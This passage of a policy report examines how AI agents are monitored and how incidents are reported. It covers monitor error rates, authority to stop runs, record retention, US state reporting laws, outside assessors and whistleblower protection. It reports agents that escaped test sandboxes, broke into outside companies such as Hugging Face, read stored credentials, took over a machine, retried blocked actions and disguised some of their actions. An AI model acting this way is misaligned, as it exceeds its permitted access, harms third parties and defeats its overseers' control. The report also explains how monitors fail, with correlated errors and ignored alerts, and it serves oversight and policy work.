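Combining several monitors, the usual answer, works only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks will get past both. If the same false explanation misleads both, 20% may still get through. A second monitor that reads the same reasoning as the first may add very little, while one that watches network traffic could add a lot.

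Anthropic has also built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But Anthropic designed it after those incidents, so this result does not show how well it would handle new kinds of behaviour.

### How many alerts to expect

Serious misconduct is so rare in these records that almost every alert will be false. After finding the January incident, Anthropic ran a wider search. It first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that contained them. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

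9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.9% of transcripts sent for closer review

9.2 million ÷ 7 ≈ 1.3 million reviews for each serious run

ICE's search for Coscia's pattern was far more precise, with 91% of its alerts concerning him. Coscia repeated almost the same sequence thousands of times, whereas the AI incidents differed from one another and involved only a few runs each.

People could not have done the second stage, which at 20 minutes a transcript would have taken about 3.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,700 people. An AI model can do it much more cheaply. If each review cost 5 cents (an invented price), reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts would cost $460,000, while reviewing all 481 million would cost about $24 million. The crude first stage makes the search affordable, but the transcripts it leaves out get no further review.

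The burden on staff depends on how many harmless transcripts the second stage passes on to them. The error rates below are invented.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Time to check them at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | About 3,070 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | About 307 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92 | About 31 hours |

Even at the lowest rate, false alarms would outnumber the seven real runs by 13 to 1. A large company could still handle that many, at least for a single search.

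Live monitoring needs much lower error rates, because it checks every action and may end a run after a single flag. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, and each mistake were independent, the chance of interrupting a harmless run of that length would be:

1 − 0.999^1,881 ≈ 0.85, or 85%

At one action in 10,000, it would be about 17%. False alarms are also why Anthropic does not use its standard hacking safeguards in cybersecurity tests. In each of the three incidents, those safeguards would have flagged more than 40% of the model's steps, including many before it reached the internet. They would have stopped the attacks by stopping the test.

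None of these figures measures how many incidents a monitor misses. Finding four cases that Anthropic already knew about was an easy test. When AISI built a monitor for cheating, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples that staff had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI still treats the resulting counts as minimums.

### Authority to stop a run

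An alert shortens the response gap only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. And staff did receive an alert on 27 June, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

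OpenAI has since changed the default response. The company aims for its system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The new rule would have required them to pause the tests by about 13:03. An effective pause would have prevented the agents from reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, at 14:43 and from taking full control of one of the underlying machines just before 16:00.

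It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June. Staff correctly traced that day's alert to a cybersecurity test and might not have classed scanning inside such a test as severe.

The rule also gives the duty to several teams. At Scotiabank, three compliance officers had information about spoofing but failed to prevent more of it. A company could reduce the risk that no one acts by naming one person on each shift who must stop a suspicious run or record a reason for letting it continue. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut down a run automatically.

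If OpenAI had stopped all the affected work on 26 May, around when a team first noticed the agents' activity, it would have had 46 days to investigate before the intrusion began on 11 July. By then, it had not yet started training the model that later drove the attack. Stopping on 27 June would have left 14 days, and would still have been two days before the agents are first known to have run their own code on the internal service.

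Either stop might have failed to prevent the attack. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but it resumed the tests two days later and the agents soon found another way onto the internet. The extra weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to work out how the agents were communicating, and had kept the tests off until it fixed the problem. Whoever approves a restart should therefore have to explain what caused the alert.

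When a monitor stops an agent, it also has to end the run, because a warning may not be enough. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder about which systems were within the task's limits. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own steps came in between. After a monitor blocked one action, the model often tried a similar one, much as Swift Trade found another broker after Merrill Lynch imposed its limits.

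### Searching old records again

The London Stock Exchange learned the extent of Swift Trade's layering by running a new search program over old data. AI companies also need to search their past records whenever they discover a new kind of misconduct. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model behind the attack. The same search during training might have exposed the trend before the model took part in any cybersecurity test.

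Such searches are possible only if the transcripts still exist. Under a hypothetical policy of deleting transcripts after 90 days, Anthropic would have lost the evidence of its January incident and perhaps of the earliest April incident. CME Group's rules, by comparison, require brokers to keep electronic order messages for at least five years.

A company also needs a complete list of its runs that shows which ones could reach the internet in practice. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the search did not include the relevant transcripts, so a better monitor would not have helped.

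### Privacy, cost and ignored alerts

Complete transcripts can contain other people's private information. Opus 4.7 downloaded the e-mail addresses of a real company's users, so the transcript that proves the misconduct may also contain those addresses. A company that keeps such records for years has to restrict who can open them and remove personal details that investigators no longer need.

Privacy is a stronger objection when companies monitor agents that employees or customers use, because the transcripts can reveal what those people are working on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both expanded monitoring of their own staff's agents. As a compromise, monitors could work with run numbers, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail uses customer codes, and staff could look up the person behind a run only after a serious alert. This would not fully protect anyone whose identity was obvious from the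 transcript. Privacy is a much weaker objection to monitoring the tests in which the 2026 incidents happened, because those agents were working for the organization that ran the test.

Incidents have interrupted AI training and testing. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its own incident in July. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing only around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These costs and delays came largely from adding protection after something had gone wrong. Continuous monitoring also costs money, mainly for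 computing, but it might avoid some long pauses.

Staff who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. This has already happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged some model training tasks as faulty, but reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A faulty training task is less urgent than an attack in progress, but a reviewer with a long list of alerts may treat both the same way. JPMorgan also failed to investigate its surveillance alerts adequately while its traders continued to spoof.

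Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing an alert. OpenAI's 30-minute limit could encourage reviewers to dismiss alerts, because their only alternative is to pause expensive work. A second person could check a sample of dismissed alerts each week. The company could also plant known examples of misconduct among the alerts and measure how many the reviewers catch. With only seven serious runs in 481 million transcripts, a reviewer might otherwise never see an example.

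## Reporting, outside scrutiny and the people who notice first

Outsiders noticed some of the AI incidents of 2026 first, as they had with Swift Trade's orders. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Journalists exposed another case, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a Reuters report that linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

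Outsiders are less likely to notice a break-in than a false order, because an agent can copy data from a server without anyone noticing. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach about its July findings had noticed nothing. Developers therefore need to warn victims and each other, and victims need a way to warn developers.

### Which incidents developers must report

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but three states require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. For these states, the table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which is part of the RAISE Act, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The last row covers the European Union's AI Act.

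| Law | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened | 72 hours |
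| EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No fixed starting point | "Without undue delay" |

All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also define incidents in much the same way. California's definition covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
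- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, so only the category on deception could plausibly apply. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exemption is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

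Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had disguised some of their actions. It is debatable whether such small deceptions showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges that first, because the state relies mainly on the developer's own report.

New York's legislature had earlier passed a broader definition. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The Hugging Face attack would have had a much better chance of qualifying under that definition. But on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack, the governor signed a final version that brought key definitions closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI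 Models*, 2026).

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A theft of credentials might or might not qualify. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Act's 15-day limit applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

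### What a deadline can speed up

These deadlines depend on what the developer knows. The next table shows when reports would have been due if all the state laws had been in force and had covered the 2026 incidents.

| What the company knew | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: an OpenAI team notices that agents have reached the internet | About 29 May | About 10 June | 21 July |
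| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents control an internal service | 8 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack | 23 July | 4 August | 21 July |
| 24 July: Anthropic has found its first three incidents | 27 July | 8 August | 30 July |

The deadline would have made little difference for Anthropic. The company took about 12 to 16 weeks to detect the earliest of the three incidents and another six days to announce it, so even an immediate announcement would have cut the total delay by only 5% to 7%. Any deadline for the January incident would not have started until August, when staff found it.

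OpenAI's case gives more support to a short deadline. If a 72-hour deadline had run from the discovery on 5 July, a report would have been due three days before the intrusion began. Even if the state had not acted in time, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and the leaders responsible for incident response might have learned of it.

The earlier date of 26 May raises the problem the Supreme Court discussed in *Gabelli*. One team had noticed the activity, but it is unclear whether its knowledge would count as the company's. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois stops a developer from waiting for a formal conclusion, but it does not require anyone to look for incidents. A company that reviews fewer transcripts will have fewer incidents to report.

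A duty to search would deal with this more directly. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposed definition would cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, which fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

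California could also build on SB 53, which already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state could require each summary to list the test runs that had internet access, how many of them the company had searched and what it found. A complete search every three months would probably have found Anthropic's January incident by the spring.

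### Confidential reports and public warnings

Reports under the California and New York laws are exempt from public records requests. California's first annual summary of anonymous, combined figures is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. As of early December, the public therefore has no official count of reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

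Confidentiality protects security details that another attacker could use. But OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report, Anthropic might not have searched. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to other parts of government but does not mention passing them to other developers.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports among states. That would help officials compare incidents, but developers would also need a warning. The warning could omit the company's name and the technical details but still describe the type of test, the route to the internet and the signs to look for.

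### Tracing an agent to its operator

Hugging Face knew it was facing an AI agent and had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions, but it did not know whose agent it was. GSA had faced a similar problem in 2007, when it could see Swift Trade's orders but not who had placed them. A market regulator can demand that name from a broker, but there is no equivalent request that every operator of AI agents must answer.

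Developers could attach a signed code to each request their agents send, which other companies could check but the agent could not forge. This would identify agents that used the normal connection. The code would not help if an agent took over someone else's server and sent requests from there, so a missing code could not prove that an attacker was human or belonged to another company.

A shared contact desk would cover more cases. Suppose a payroll company sees a break-in at 2:14 a.m. and sends the time and its server's address to the desk. The desk forwards them to every registered developer, and each searches its network records for connections to that address between 2:10 and 2:20. One finds a match, pauses the agent's run and calls the payroll company. If the agent had attacked through another company's server, that company would have to search its records too.

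The desk would need staff at night and at weekends. OpenAI's agents took over servers at Hugging Face within hours, so a reply on the next working day could come too late.

Current laws give outsiders only limited ways to report problems. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must name three contacts to answer government inquiries. When it releases a model, it must also publish a way for people to contact it, though a web form might satisfy this and the law sets no deadline for a reply. In both New York and California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

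Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened registration on 10 November, so the state will soon have a list of contacts. Letting verified victims use that list would be a small change. It would not help with operators the law doesn't cover, but it would have given Hugging Face a short list of companies to call.

### Assessors inside the companies

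Outside assessors can look for incidents before a victim complains. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. The company compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

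OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic's staff found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR, which is some evidence that outside scrutiny speeds up detection. Six people can ask for a complete list of test runs, check how staff handled old alerts and question people whose accounts conflict, even though they cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts.

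The agreed scope of an outside investigation matters a great deal. OpenAI kept its own response out of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. If an assessor could publish the unredacted dates when an incident was first flagged, when it was recognized and when it was stopped, outsiders could measure the delay without learning any trade secrets.

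Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess. An assessor that publishes embarrassing findings could lose access when its agreement ends. METR also works with both companies, so a dispute with METR or a mistake in its methods could affect scrutiny of both.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law and whether its internal controls work. That could expose a company that never searches its records, but an annual audit would be slow to find an individual incident.

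### Protection for staff

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored an alert, as at JPMorgan and Scotiabank. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

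These protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained the internal service at OpenAI and saw agents' messages there might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident, so failing to report it was not a violation. An employee could instead report any failure by the company to follow its published safety framework, which SB 53 treats as a violation.

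The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee. Its protections start in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York dropped whistleblower protections from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 offers no reward like the one that may have attracted the trader who reported Sarao.

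It would be simpler to protect anyone who reports unauthorized access to an outside system than to ask employees to judge whether the access poses a catastrophic risk. The engineer in the example would only need to know that the agents had accessed a system without permission.

### Market supervision as a model

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance and uses learned spoofing as its example. The right-hand column extends these layers to AI agents in general.

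| Layer | Use against spoofing | Possible use for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Controls beside each model | Steer a trading program away from spoofing within milliseconds | Block an agent's forbidden action |
| Controls across the firm | Combine orders from all the firm's programs to find spoofing they share | Search all of a developer's runs together |
| Regulator's own programs | Look for patterns across firms and alert investigators | Compare reports from developers and victims |
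| Independent audit | Check the firm's records and controls | Check which runs and alerts the developer reviewed |

The design's main advantage is that each layer can find what the layer below misses. Two programs might each place orders that look innocent, and only the firm-wide check would connect them. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence was split between two companies, so only the third layer could have connected it without waiting for the companies to share it.

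The evidence for the design is limited. Kurshan and colleagues explain where existing tools would fit, but they do not test the four layers together. In one study they cite, a model learned to disguise spoofing as market making, and training against a detector eventually turned it into a legitimate market maker. Byrd's detector reduced spoofing but did not make his learning program harmless.

The regulator's layer would be the hardest to transfer to AI agents, because the Consolidated Audit Trail took fourteen years from proposal to completion and AI transcripts vary far more than orders do. Kurshan and colleagues would make the data anonymous, which protects companies but keeps the regulator from knowing which one to call. A code that the regulator could trace to a company in an emergency would be more useful. Starting with incident reports and network records would be much cheaper than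 collecting every transcript.

An industry body could run the contact desk and pass on warnings. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether a group like FINRA might set standards for the most advanced AI. In September, three state lawmakers called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a body might have warned AISI about Claude Mythos 5 in time.

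The strongest objection is a conflict of interest like the one critics alleged at CME. An AI body would probably face a worse one, because a few large developers would provide most of its money and be the main companies it oversees. FINRA also has power over its members because US law requires most stockbrokers to join, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary pact. It would be safer for the body to pass reports on than to rule on them, with a government agency able to see every report and impose penalties.

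### Legal risk and small developers

A company that admits to a break-in may be giving evidence against itself. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under US computer law. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but does not stop officials from using them in a case. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to write as little as possible, or to put off concluding that it has a reportable incident, because that conclusion starts the reporting deadline.

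The market cases suggest a partial remedy. Prosecutors declined to charge the financial institution that had reported its own bond traders, whereas Scotiabank had to pay far more after it misstated the extent of the spoofing it had reported. AI regulators could likewise reduce penalties for a prompt and complete report, and withdraw the reduction if the company had hidden something. The state laws already let developers correct a report, which matters because Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was partly wrong. Full immunity would go too far, since a company could then neglect its monitoring and avoid penalties by reporting itself.

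The burden on small developers is a weaker objection to the present laws. The laws apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, a scale few can afford. Most of the paperwork falls on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers above the training threshold must also report incidents, but the fines in California and New York apply only to the larger developers.

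The limits create a different problem, because a small company can run a capable agent without having trained the model. If the agent broke into another company's systems, these laws might not require the small company to report anything. Extending every duty to small companies could cost them more than the risk justified. A narrower rule could require anyone who runs hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off to keep the network records for a year, name a contact and tell the victim within 72 hours of finding a break-in.
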